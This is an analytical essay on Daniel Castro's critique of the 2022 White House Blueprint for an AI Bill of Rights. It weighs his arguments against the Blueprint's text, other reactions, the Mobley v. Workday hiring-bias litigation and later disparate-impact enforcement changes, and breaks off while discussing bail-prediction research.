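# Daniel Castro's Critique of the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

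## What was the Blueprint, and what did Castro say about it?

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (the Blueprint). It set out principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and other software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, medical treatment or bail, but nobody was legally required to follow them. Daniel Castro, then director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington research centre, rejected the Blueprint the day it came out. In a three-paragraph press statement, *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong*, he argued mainly that Americans do not need separate rules for algorithms and that the White House was disparaging a technology it ought to promote.

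### From a magazine essay to a white paper

Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson, his deputy for science and society, had proposed the idea a year earlier, in WIRED on 8 October 2021. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans had adopted the first Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed another to guard against powerful technologies. They cited failures such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, a health algorithm that understated kidney disease in Black patients, and hiring tools that rejected qualified women because the existing staff were mostly men.

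Lander and Nelson suggested four possible rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects your civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free of pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm harms you. They suggested that the federal government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that didn't respect them, requiring its contractors to use technology that did, or filling gaps with new laws and regulations. These were only possibilities, but they may help explain why some critics later read the voluntary Blueprint as a first draft of regulation.

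The same essay opened a public request for information about biometrics, meaning technologies that identify people, or guess things about them, from faces, voices, movements or heart rates. OSTP says it then spent a year holding panel discussions, listening sessions and meetings, and provided a public email address for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought this fell well short of an open process. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), sent to OSTP's new director two weeks after the Blueprint was published, the Chamber complained that the only formal request for information had covered biometrics, not AI in general. OSTP's own description of the consultation mentions only one formal request.

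The finished document applies to any "automated system", OSTP's term for software or a process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, whether or not it is AI, provided that it could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. OSTP stated five principles and then, in a much longer "technical companion", spelled out what it expected under each. In plain words, with one expectation apiece:

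1. Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before they release it and keep monitoring it afterwards. They should also give independent evaluators, including journalists, researchers and outside auditors, access to it.
2. Protection from algorithmic discrimination: a system should not treat people unjustifiably worse because of race, sex, age, disability or any other characteristic that the law protects. Wherever a system in use disfavours such a group, the organisation running it should document the disparity and justify keeping the system.
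3. Data privacy: organisations should collect only the data they strictly need and should seek permission for it. They should ask again if the use changes, if a time limit runs out or if the data passes to someone else.
4. Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is at work and how it contributed to the result. The explanation should arrive with the decision or soon after it.
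5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out in favour of a human where that is appropriate, and to reach one when the system fails. In criminal justice, employment, education and health, a person should consider adverse or high-risk decisions.

The Blueprint's protections were recommendations, and neither companies nor federal agencies had to follow them. In a page-long legal disclaimer before the foreword, OSTP called the Blueprint "non-binding" and wrote that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint did not change any statute or regulation or direct a new interpretation of one, and it created no right that a person could enforce in court against the government or anyone else. OSTP also wrote that the principles did not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence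 activities. An employer could therefore use an untested hiring program without telling applicants and face no penalty unless it broke an existing law. OSTP acknowledged that some of the protections it described would require new laws or policies.

### Castro, his think tank and its funders

Before he moved into technology policy, Castro was an analyst at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. He checked the security of the agencies' computer systems, according to the Wilson Center's short biography *Daniel Castro*. In 2007 he joined the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that Robert Atkinson had founded the year before. He rose to vice president and also ran ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to the center's *About the Center*. On 4 May 2026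 Castro succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president.

ITIF is a nonpartisan nonprofit whose statement of principles calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and holds that policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. Its money comes from corporations, foundations and individuals. The July 2026 version of ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as companies in other industries, such as Pfizer, Walmart and Norfolk Southern. (The donors of 2022 may have differed.) Companies that build and sell AI therefore help fund an organisation that argues against special rules for AI. This is a good reason to check Castro's claims, but not to dismiss them, especially as parts of the same industry welcomed the Blueprint.

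Castro published his general position well before 2022. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) attack the precautionary principle, which they define as holding that anyone proposing a technology that may harm the public or the environment must prove it will not, and that governments should limit its use until they do. They accept this principle for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. For AI they prefer an "innovation principle", which holds that most new technologies do good and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and regulate case by case, where markets, lawsuits and existing rules are unlikely to suffice and the potential harm is more than minor.

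Castro and McLaughlin support some regulation. They want governments to hold the operator of an algorithm responsible for the harm it causes, with penalties that rise with the operator's negligence and the severity of the harm. They also want police forces to test facial recognition for accuracy across races and genders before relying on it. But they oppose bans, licensing requirements and costly procedures that apply before anyone has shown harm.

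Castro also took part in the consultation that preceded the Blueprint. On 14 January 2022, he and Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, answered OSTP's request for information on biometrics. ITIF's *RFI Response* (2022) is much more measured than what Castro wrote that October. It first separates recognition from inference, which OSTP had grouped together. Recognition means judging whether two samples, such as two photographs, come from the same person, while inference means estimating something about a person, such as age or mood. On recognition, Omaar and Castro cite ITIF's earlier analysis of tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which found "undetectable" differences between demographic groups for the most accurate identification algorithms. On inference, they say age estimation had improved a lot but emotion recognition had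 little scientific support.

Omaar and Castro wanted policymakers to judge a technology by its best examples, since the average product gives a much worse impression. This standard is generous, because when a mediocre system misidentifies someone, the existence of a better one doesn't help that person. Omaar and Castro's own requests to the government also make sense only if buyers sometimes choose badly.

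The filing acknowledges that any system that collects biometric data "raises autonomy and discrimination risks". It gives the example of a company that tracks its delivery drivers' eyes for safety. Studies have found that people with autism react differently to stimuli while driving, so the employer might be able to infer which drivers are autistic, which those drivers would rather keep private, and might then discriminate against them. The filing also notes that safer driving is a real benefit. It treats virtual reality as a greater concern because of the amount of data involved, citing an estimate from a Stanford laboratory of just under two million recordings of body language in a single 20-minute session.

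Their remedies stopped short of what they called "strict limits or bans". They asked the government to expand independent public testing, with results by race, gender and age, noting that NIST had run no large evaluation of age estimation from faces since 2014. They also wanted public money for more diverse datasets and voluntary privacy guidelines for virtual reality. For every biometric system the federal government buys, they asked for performance standards, including error rates by age, race and gender. These standards resemble one of the enforcement ideas in Lander and Nelson's essay. In January 2022, Castro and OSTP agreed that some of these systems could discriminate and that federal purchasing was a sensible policy tool, but they disagreed about how much more the government should do.

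### The statement of 4 October 2022

Castro's response to the finished Blueprint, which ITIF dates to the day of publication, shows little of that common ground. He opens by calling the Blueprint "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights". His first substantive claim is that Americans do not need new "laws, regulations, or guidelines" devoted exclusively to protecting their civil liberties from algorithms. Because he included guidelines, he was objecting even to voluntary advice, and merely pointing to the disclaimer would not answer him. The claim is also in slight tension with his request, nine months earlier, for federal standards on the error rates of biometric systems. Castro could reply that a purchasing standard governs what agencies buy and is narrower than a bill of rights, but he does not discuss this in the statement.

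The second claim is his reason for the first. Castro writes that using AI does not give a business a "get out of jail free" card, because the laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance apply equally to digital and non-digital risks. The only legal provision he names is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government but does not restrain private employers or lenders. He cites no statute that does, so his claim that existing law suffices is an assertion that needs to be checked against the law.

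Castro then accuses the White House of vilifying AI and vastly overstating its risks. As evidence, he says the Blueprint describes digital technologies like AI as "among the great challenges posed to democracy". Those words do open the foreword, but the full sentence is about the use of technology "in ways that threaten the rights of the American public". Castro omits that condition, which makes OSTP appear to be criticizing the technology itself rather than certain uses of it. In the next paragraph, OSTP credits automated systems with "extraordinary benefits", from predicting storm paths to identifying diseases. Castro has a better case on emphasis, since the foreword starts with the harms and the companion illustrates its principles with many pages of examples of systems that went wrong.

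Castro argues that this vilification makes it harder for the United States to compete with China in AI. He asks, rhetorically, what recent graduate would want a career building technology that the nation's highest officials have labelled "dangerous, biased, and ineffective". His argument assumes that official language affects career choices and that those choices affect national competitiveness. He offers no evidence for either link, such as a survey of graduates, enrolment or hiring figures, or an earlier case in which a government's criticism drove people out of a profession. The argument can still apply to the Blueprint, which has no legal force, because the harm he describes would come from the language alone.

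In his last paragraph, Castro grants that AI systems "can and will improve", and says they will improve fastest through a national strategy to speed up AI development and adoption. He argues that the administration should press Congress to vote on a comprehensive federal data protection law rather than spend political capital on non-binding guidelines. This is consistent with his opening claim that existing law is good enough if the new law would protect personal data whatever technology handles it, since he had objected to rules written exclusively for algorithms. OSTP also acknowledged the gap, writing in the Blueprint that the United States lacked a comprehensive framework for personal data.

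In his statement on the day of the Blueprint's release, Castro does not compare AI with human decision-makers. He does not say that people are more biased than algorithms, or that the Blueprint sets a higher standard for a machine than for a loan officer. He made that comparison in his 2019 report with McLaughlin and developed it in a February 2023 report on AI regulation.

### Other reactions that month

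Civil rights organisations mostly welcomed the Blueprint. Two weeks after its release, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2022) gathered endorsements from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. These endorsements are not a fair sample of opinion, because the office was collecting praise for its own work, but they are public statements of support from established groups. ReNika Moore of the ACLU used the analogy that Castro found insulting, arguing that the Constitution's Bill of Rights protects people from the government and that people now also need protection from faulty and discriminatory AI.

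Much of the criticism was the opposite of Castro's, holding that the Blueprint did too little. Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* quotes Khari Johnson of WIRED, who called the document "toothless against Big Tech" because it had no power over the companies that do most to shape how AI spreads. Gizmodo's *Biden’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’ Sounds Nice, But That’s About It* also found no meaningful means of enforcement. Moore praised the Blueprint but wanted no exemptions for law enforcement or national security, where she thought harms to marginalised groups were more common and more severe.

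In *AI Bill of Rights*, Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, defended the Blueprint against the criticism that it was unenforceable. She noted that many articles of the original Bill of Rights were also unenforceable when first drafted, and she valued the Blueprint as a statement that AI is a civil rights matter. But she too disliked the long disclaimer, which read to her like a line-by-line negotiation with people who wanted fewer limits, and she saw gaps on policing, defence and low-wage workers.

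Business groups were divided over the Blueprint, and the response closest to Castro's was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America’s Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022), also issued on 4 October. Jordan Crenshaw, who spoke for the Chamber, shared Castro's worry about global competition and his wish for a national privacy law, but Crenshaw's criticism was more conditional. He said some recommendations could do damage "if enacted into rules" and that the definition of an automated system was so broad that it might cover basic computing. The Chamber also saw voluntary frameworks of the kind NIST was then writing as an alternative, whereas Castro's wording leaves little room for any guidelines that deal only with algorithms and civil liberties.

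By contrast, BSA (2022), the trade association of the enterprise software industry, welcomed the Blueprint. It thought that baseline expectations for developers could raise public trust in AI, and it was already campaigning for companies to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress' *Initiative counters discrimination in education, employment, housing, health* is more mixed. Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of this centre-left coalition of technology companies, said the White House was right to focus on discrimination, but he faulted the principles for a "blind spot" about what AI does well, such as making vehicles safer and detecting discrimination. His criticism is a milder form of Castro's complaint about emphasis.

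That left Castro fairly isolated. When IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published *6 Reactions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights* on 14 October, it presented him as the dissenter. According to an excerpt on ITIF's website, the magazine introduced his press release as "a very different take" and said he worried about what new regulations might do to industry. The excerpt then quotes the first two paragraphs of his statement, which do not mention industry's compliance costs.

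## Did the Blueprint single out AI for harms that existing law already covers?

Castro claimed in his statement that the White House had vilified AI and that existing law already protected Americans from the harms it described. The first claim is mostly wrong as worded, though he had a point about the Blueprint's emphasis. The second is partly right, but federal agencies have made those legal protections harder to rely on since 2025.

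### How the Blueprint describes AI

Castro took his main evidence of vilification from the foreword's opening sentence, but cut the words that limited it to harmful uses of technology. He also overgeneralized when he claimed that officials had labelled AI "dangerous, biased, and ineffective". The closest words in the foreword are about systems meant to help with patient care, which OSTP said "have proven unsafe, ineffective, or biased". OSTP was criticizing some products in one field, and it added that such harms were "not inevitable".

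The complaint about emphasis holds up better. OSTP illustrated its five principles with more than thirty short examples of things going wrong. In one, a sepsis prediction model used in hospitals raised so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them. In another, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she went without pain relief because her doctors were afraid to override it. The Blueprint has no comparable list of successes, and most of its positive examples describe safeguards, such as audits and notices, rather than things AI does well. Someone who knew AI only from this document would think worse of it than the full record justifies, though that emphasis is natural in a document about preventing harm.

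OSTP's staff had heard this complaint before Castro made it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, told Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that early drafts of the idea met a lot of internal resistance from people asking why the team was "dissing on tech". He compared the protections to safety belts, which let people drive faster without making cars worse. He also thought the first Trump administration had talked up AI's benefits and treated its harms as an afterthought, so the Blueprint's emphasis on harms was partly a deliberate correction.

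### Which systems the Blueprint covers

OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not it uses AI.

The first part covers nearly any software that helps make a decision or collects data about people, but excludes what OSTP called "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. The second part limits this to systems with serious consequences, for example in policing, housing, credit, employment, health care or government benefits. OSTP's examples include ankle monitors, licence plate readers, plagiarism detectors and electrical grid controls.

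OSTP said it took this approach because definitions of AI change quickly and because "less technologically sophisticated tools" can do the same harm. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that what counted as AI in October 2022 might change by November.

Suppose one employer ranks job applicants with machine learning, another uses a spreadsheet formula, and a third has a manager sort paper CVs by instinct. The Blueprint applies to the first two but not the third. OSTP can therefore deny that it singled out AI, but it did single out decisions made with computers.

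The breadth of the test is open to a different objection, which Castro made four months later in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023). He advises policymakers to consider alternatives first, such as industry codes of practice, and to follow his ten principles if they still decide to regulate. The fifth principle is to define AI precisely. As a counterexample, he cites the European Union's AI Act, which at first defined AI so broadly that it would probably have covered Microsoft Excel. He argues that such a definition imposes substantial costs on companies whose products contain only basic analytics.

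This objection is weaker against the Blueprint than against the AI Act. Castro warns against broad definitions where policymakers "only intend to regulate" machine learning that people cannot interpret, but OSTP meant to cover simpler tools too. The second part of the test also excludes most spreadsheets, since few are used to decide who gets a job. And because the Blueprint is voluntary, it imposes no compliance costs on companies that ignore it. Still, "meaningfully" is vague, and OSTP's list of examples includes wellness apps and smart home systems, so a company that wanted to follow the Blueprint could reasonably wonder whether it applied.

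Castro's two objections are also in tension, because OSTP would have singled out AI more if it had defined its subject more narrowly. He can resolve this by arguing that governments should mostly regulate harmful conduct, whether a person or a machine is responsible, which is roughly his position.

### The argument against "AI myopia"

The fourth principle in Castro's report is to avoid "AI myopia", or fixing only the part of a problem that involves AI. Under this principle, he says the Blueprint lists concerns that are not unique to AI, such as biased hiring and credit scoring, a lack of recourse for people who receive an unfavourable decision, and weak consumer privacy.

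Castro's main example is hiring, and one of OSTP's own cases illustrates his argument. A company built a hiring tool that learned from the records of its mostly male staff, and the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A woman rejected by this tool is no worse off than one rejected by a prejudiced recruiter. A rule that covers only the software would not help the second woman, and the company could comply by going back to prejudiced recruiters. Castro concludes that regulators should aim to end all biased hiring. He adds that AI might help by making hiring more objective, and that a fixation on AI can draw attention away from people already working on the wider problem.

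Castro says the same about facial recognition. A city that bans its police from using it will prevent wrongful arrests caused by faulty matches, but not those with other causes.

This shows that rules for AI are not enough, but they could still help. A ban that prevents a few wrongful arrests does some good, and the same legislators can also reform the police. Castro also has to assume that attention to AI crowds out the broader work. That may happen, but he offers no evidence that it has, and no figures for his statement that AI is often "a relatively small part of the problem".

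OSTP was also less short-sighted than Castro suggests. The Blueprint describes a Justice Department campaign against redlining, in which lenders avoid communities of colour, whether or not they use an algorithm. It also recommends an ethical review of decisions that use sensitive data and might limit people's rights or opportunities, "whether the decision is automated or not". In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution cited a federal plan on unfair home valuations as a good example of the administration's approach. The plan calls for regulating valuation software, which makes larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods, but as one part of a larger problem with appraisals. Even so, most of the Blueprint's expectations apply only to automated systems.

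Castro had made a more practical version of the argument twelve days before the Blueprint came out. The District of Columbia was considering a Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, which would have required organisations to disclose how they used personal information in algorithmic decisions. In *Testimony of Daniel Castro* (2022), he told the committee that if people were getting too little notice of how organisations made decisions about them, the law should require notice from every organisation, whether it used "a computer algorithm or a human process". His proposal is better than just complaining about myopia because it offers an alternative. It would also regulate more businesses than the bill would have.

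### Does existing law reach AI?

The sixth principle in Castro's report is to enforce existing rules. Employers must obey anti-discrimination laws whether or not they use a computer to help choose whom to hire, and lenders must obey fair lending rules however they assess risk. In his earlier testimony, he cited laws such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which bans employment discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin), the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act. He wanted the government to enforce and strengthen such laws and clarify how they apply to AI.

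OSTP agreed with some of this, writing in the Blueprint that the Constitution or existing statutes already required some of the protections and citing the civil rights laws. It also presented two agencies' work as examples of its principles in practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had explained how hiring software could violate the rights of disabled applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they use an algorithm they don't understand. Castro cited both agencies as examples of using existing authority.

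Castro's approval of this guidance is hard to reconcile with his October 2022 claim that Americans needed no new guidelines devoted to algorithms and civil liberties. The best explanation is that the agencies were clarifying laws that already bound companies, whereas OSTP was proposing protections that went further.

The most prominent test of existing laws is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

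Workday replied that the discrimination laws did not apply to it because it only supplied software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California let the main claims go ahead. The statutes cover an employer's "agents" as well as the employer, and she held that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as an agent because its customers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to its tools. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), she also observed that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to a machine and delegating it to a person. That observation is very close to what Castro had said about existing law, but Lin was ruling only on whether the allegations were plausible, not on whether they were true.

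Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Under this theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even when nobody meant to discriminate.

In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the legal bar at this stage was low and that the EEOC had backed Mobley. Workday's tools had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (June 2026) reported that the company would also have to answer claims under California law.

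More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

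### What existing law leaves out

Workday's latest arguments show why OSTP wanted more than the existing laws provide. To belong to the group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues "there is no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority. The company says 112 of the employers concerned had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from both.

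Workday may be right, but an applicant who sees only a rejection can't tell which kind of employer sent it. OSTP had described this problem in the Blueprint, writing that an applicant might not know whether a person had rejected their CV or an algorithm had moved it to the bottom of the list. A law against discrimination is of limited use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds to invoke it. Federal law already requires lenders to explain some refusals of credit, and OSTP wanted people to have notice and explanations in every sector. Castro would presumably answer, as he did in his testimony, that any such duty should cover human decisions too. That is a reasonable way to design the duty, but it would still require a new law.

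The Blueprint's call for testing is also relevant to the case. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over contained no ages. OSTP wanted organisations to test systems for disparities by age, among other characteristics, both before and after deployment. An employer that had done so would have had some of the evidence that is now missing.

Engler described another gap to Hendrix in 2022. The EEOC could act against employers that used discriminatory software but not against the companies that sold it. This gap will shrink, at least for people who sue on their own behalf, if the courts ultimately accept that a vendor can be an employer's agent.

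OSTP also wanted to protect people whom discrimination law largely does not cover. It asked developers to consider how their systems would affect rural residents and people in persistent poverty, even where no law clearly gave them specific protection. Whether the law should protect these groups from unfair algorithms is a question of values, and the protections other groups already have do not settle it.

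### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

Castro's sixth principle also depends on agencies being willing to enforce the rules, and since January 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact claims, the kind on which Mobley relies. Chang traces the main steps. On 27 January 2025 the EEOC took down its 2023 guidance on how Title VII's disparate-impact provisions apply to hiring algorithms, which was the kind of guidance Castro had recommended. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared it federal policy to eliminate "the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies to give such cases low priority, including those under Title VII. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal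 money.

None of this repealed Title VII. As Chang pointed out in September 2026, the statute's text still provides for disparate-impact claims, an executive order cannot change that text, and private plaintiffs can still bring those claims. Chang also argues that the case for treating Workday as an agent is safe because it rests on the wording of Title VII and ordinary agency law, not on the EEOC's opinion.

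The age claim is more open to challenge. Workday argued that an earlier decision letting job applicants bring disparate-impact claims over age relied on deference to the EEOC, and that the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024. Lin rejected this argument, but Workday raised it again in March 2026 when it asked for permission to appeal.

The retreat formally treats people and software alike, as Castro would want, but it probably hurts applicants screened by software more than those screened by recruiters. A prejudiced recruiter may leave an incriminating email, but a program has no motives to expose, and its vendor can honestly say that it never meant to exclude anyone. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed early. Disparate impact may be the only part of existing law that offers applicants like him much hope.

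Castro wrote in 2022 and could not have known this would happen. The Blueprint would not have prevented it, because it was not binding. But the retreat undermines the idea that existing law makes new law unnecessary, since how much existing law protects people depends on who is in office. A statute that let individuals sue would depend less on the government's priorities. The District's bill had such a provision, but Castro opposed that provision in his testimony because he expected it to lead to many frivolous lawsuits.

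### Haven's reply to the critics

Janet Haven contradicted Castro in her defence of the Blueprint, though she did not mention him. She wrote that automated technologies were "largely ungoverned in the United States", which is an exaggeration given the laws on credit and employment.

Haven's point about communities is more persuasive. Discrimination law works best when a specific decision has harmed an identifiable person, as in hiring. But one of the Blueprint's examples is an algorithm that repeatedly sent police to neighbourhoods they already visited often, even if crime was higher elsewhere. Everyone who lives there may be worse off, although none of them can point to a decision about them individually. Castro's hiring example doesn't address such cases. OSTP had written that existing legal frameworks did not always deal well with harms of this kind, and Haven welcomed its proposal to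 protect communities as well as individuals.

Haven also warned that "unproven industry claims about innovation and competitiveness" must not override equity, justice and human dignity. That criticism applies fairly well to Castro's warning about China, because he offered no evidence for it.

In his 2023 report, Castro answered a similar argument from the European Commission. The Commission had considered whether the AI Act might keep some recruitment software off the market, and had concluded that the right to non-discrimination outweighed any loss of economic activity. Castro objected that the software might reduce discrimination by judging candidates more objectively, in which case keeping it off the market would harm the right the rule was meant to protect. This is a better reply than an appeal to competitiveness because it accepts that the right is important. But it works only if the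 software treats applicants more fairly than recruiters do, and Castro says only that it might.

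## Did the Blueprint hold AI to a stricter standard than human decision-makers?

OSTP asked that automated systems perform at least as well as the people they replaced, which is not a stricter standard. But it also asked the organisations using them to consult the public, test the systems in advance, give outside evaluators access, explain results and offer a human alternative, and few human decision-makers have to do any of this. Castro's double-standard objection is therefore strong when applied to these procedures, though weak when applied to performance. It does not settle whether the extra procedures are worth having.

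### Where the objection comes from

In April 2019 Castro commented to Reuters on a bill about biased algorithms, in remarks that ITIF reproduces. He said that holding algorithms to a higher standard implies that their decisions are "inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous than human ones", which he denied. He expected a higher standard to stigmatise AI, discourage people from using it and so reduce its benefits.

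The argument does not justify the word "inherently", because legislators can demand more of a technology without thinking it worse than a person. Bus drivers, for example, need a special licence because they carry more passengers, and this doesn't imply that they are worse drivers.

Castro made the objection the first of his ten principles in 2023. He tells policymakers to avoid "pro-human biases", his term for rules that forbid or burden an AI system doing what a human may lawfully do. If a security guard may check the identity of someone entering a building, an AI system should be allowed to do so too. The principle also applies to unlawful acts. If selling a piece of music would infringe someone's copyright, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program produced it. Castro considers it a penalty to make firms meet extra obligations before they can use AI, so most of what OSTP recommended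 would count as a penalty if a legislature made it compulsory.

In the guard example, the guard and the camera system do the same task but affect privacy differently. A guard glances at a face and soon forgets it, while a camera system can keep a searchable record of everyone who ever came in.

His second example is occupational licensing. Medical boards and state bars, whose members may not want the competition, can keep an AI service off the market even if it performs as well as a licensed professional, because software can't hold a licence. This is a double standard, since no level of performance would satisfy the rule. However, doctors and lawyers have to pass exams before they can practise. Equal treatment would require software to pass a comparable test, and OSTP also wanted testing before release.

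Castro's second principle is to regulate performance instead of process. He would require lenders to validate that their credit-scoring models assess risk accurately for every protected class, but let them find the cheapest way to do so rather than require them to train the models on diverse data. OSTP wanted both representative data and tests for disparities, and Castro objects here only to the first.

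The two principles don't fit together perfectly. A duty to validate credit-scoring models puts an extra obligation on lenders that use them, and Castro doesn't say whether lenders that rely on loan officers' judgement should have to test that judgement in the same way. If he thinks they shouldn't, he accepts a small double standard himself.

### Performance and procedure in the Blueprint

OSTP wanted organisations to compare a new system with their existing procedures, treating human performance as "a performance baseline for the algorithm to meet". The system should meet this baseline before deployment and throughout its life, and organisations should consider not using a system that fell short. Similarly, if a system stopped meeting equity standards and nobody could fix it, the organisation should return to its earlier procedure, but only if that procedure was fairer.

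OSTP did hold AI to a stricter standard than human decision-makers in one respect. It said that, besides documenting and justifying disparities, organisations should choose the model with the least adverse impact, and reconsider using the system if they can't reduce a disparity enough. This applies even if the old process was worse.

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Harvard economist Jason Furman advises policymakers to compare AI "with humans, not to the Almighty". OSTP's baseline mostly follows this advice, but Furman thinks even requiring AI to match humans can be too strict, because AI improves faster than people do and early use has other benefits. His argument is plausible for a convenience such as a self-driving car, and he also cites research finding that these already crash less. It is harder to accept when a program that is worse than a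 judge keeps a defendant in jail, since the later improvements will mostly benefit other people.

The Blueprint's procedures for software are much stricter than those human decision-makers usually follow. OSTP wanted developers to consult affected communities from the design stage, and to test systems in conditions close to actual use, testing again where conditions differ. It also wanted independent evaluators to have access that the organisation couldn't revoke without a verified reason. These safeguards were in addition to the notice, the explanation and the chance to opt out in favour of a human. A manager who sorts CVs by instinct does none of this. Some human decision-makers do face similar duties. Judges, for example, often have to give reasons, and people can appeal their rulings. OSTP also wanted safeguards to be proportionate to the possible harm, so a low-risk system would need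 less.

The opt-out is the clearest double standard. It would let job applicants who distrust software ask for a human recruiter, but not the reverse. In her law review article *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), Orly Lobel argues that the Biden administration's policy statements and the main American and European proposals treat human decision-making as "the gold standard". She proposes a matching right, under certain conditions, to an automated decision. Her description fits the opt-out well, but it doesn't fit OSTP's testing advice, which requires a comparison with human performance without assuming that the humans perform well.

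### A worked example

In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer. Its recruiters select 20% of the men and 14% of the women, so women's selection rate is 70% of men's. A screening tool would select 20% of the men and 17% of the women, raising that figure to 85%. The people selected are equally good at the job either way.

Discrimination law applies to both methods, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that disparate-impact claims can cover subjective judgements as well as formal tests. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact. Only the tool passes this test. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and often doubt that it could when the gap reaches two or three standard deviations. The recruiters' gap is about 3.6 standard deviations and the tool's is about 1.7. With ten times as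 many applicants, the same rates would put the tool's gap at about 5.5 standard deviations, so a large employer might still have to defend the tool.

The employer would defend its method as job-related and consistent with business necessity. A challenger could still win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt an equally good method that discriminates less, such as the tool in this example. Existing law therefore gives the employer a reason to switch to AI. It does not generally require the employer to test the tool first or tell applicants about it.

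Under the Blueprint, the employer could also switch, because the tool does better than the human baseline. It would first have to consult, test the tool and let others evaluate it. Then it would have to document and justify the remaining three-point gap and look for a version with a smaller one. It would also have to tell applicants about the tool and let them choose a recruiter instead where appropriate, although a woman who did so would lower her average chance of selection from 17% to 14%. If the employer kept its recruiters and used no software, the Blueprint would not apply.

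Under Castro's principles, the employer could adopt the tool without any of these steps. A regulator that wanted to protect women could set a performance rule for both methods, such as a minimum ratio of 0.80. The employer would then have to improve or replace its recruiters, which, on these numbers, would help women more than the Blueprint would. But the rule would work only if somebody measured the recruiters' results, and in October 2022 Castro was arguing that Americans needed no new rules.

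### What happens when people and software do the same job

The example favours Castro because of the numbers it uses. Real comparisons are more mixed. The first is bail, where a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City. They estimated that following its predictions could reduce crime (defined to include missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures come from a simulation. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

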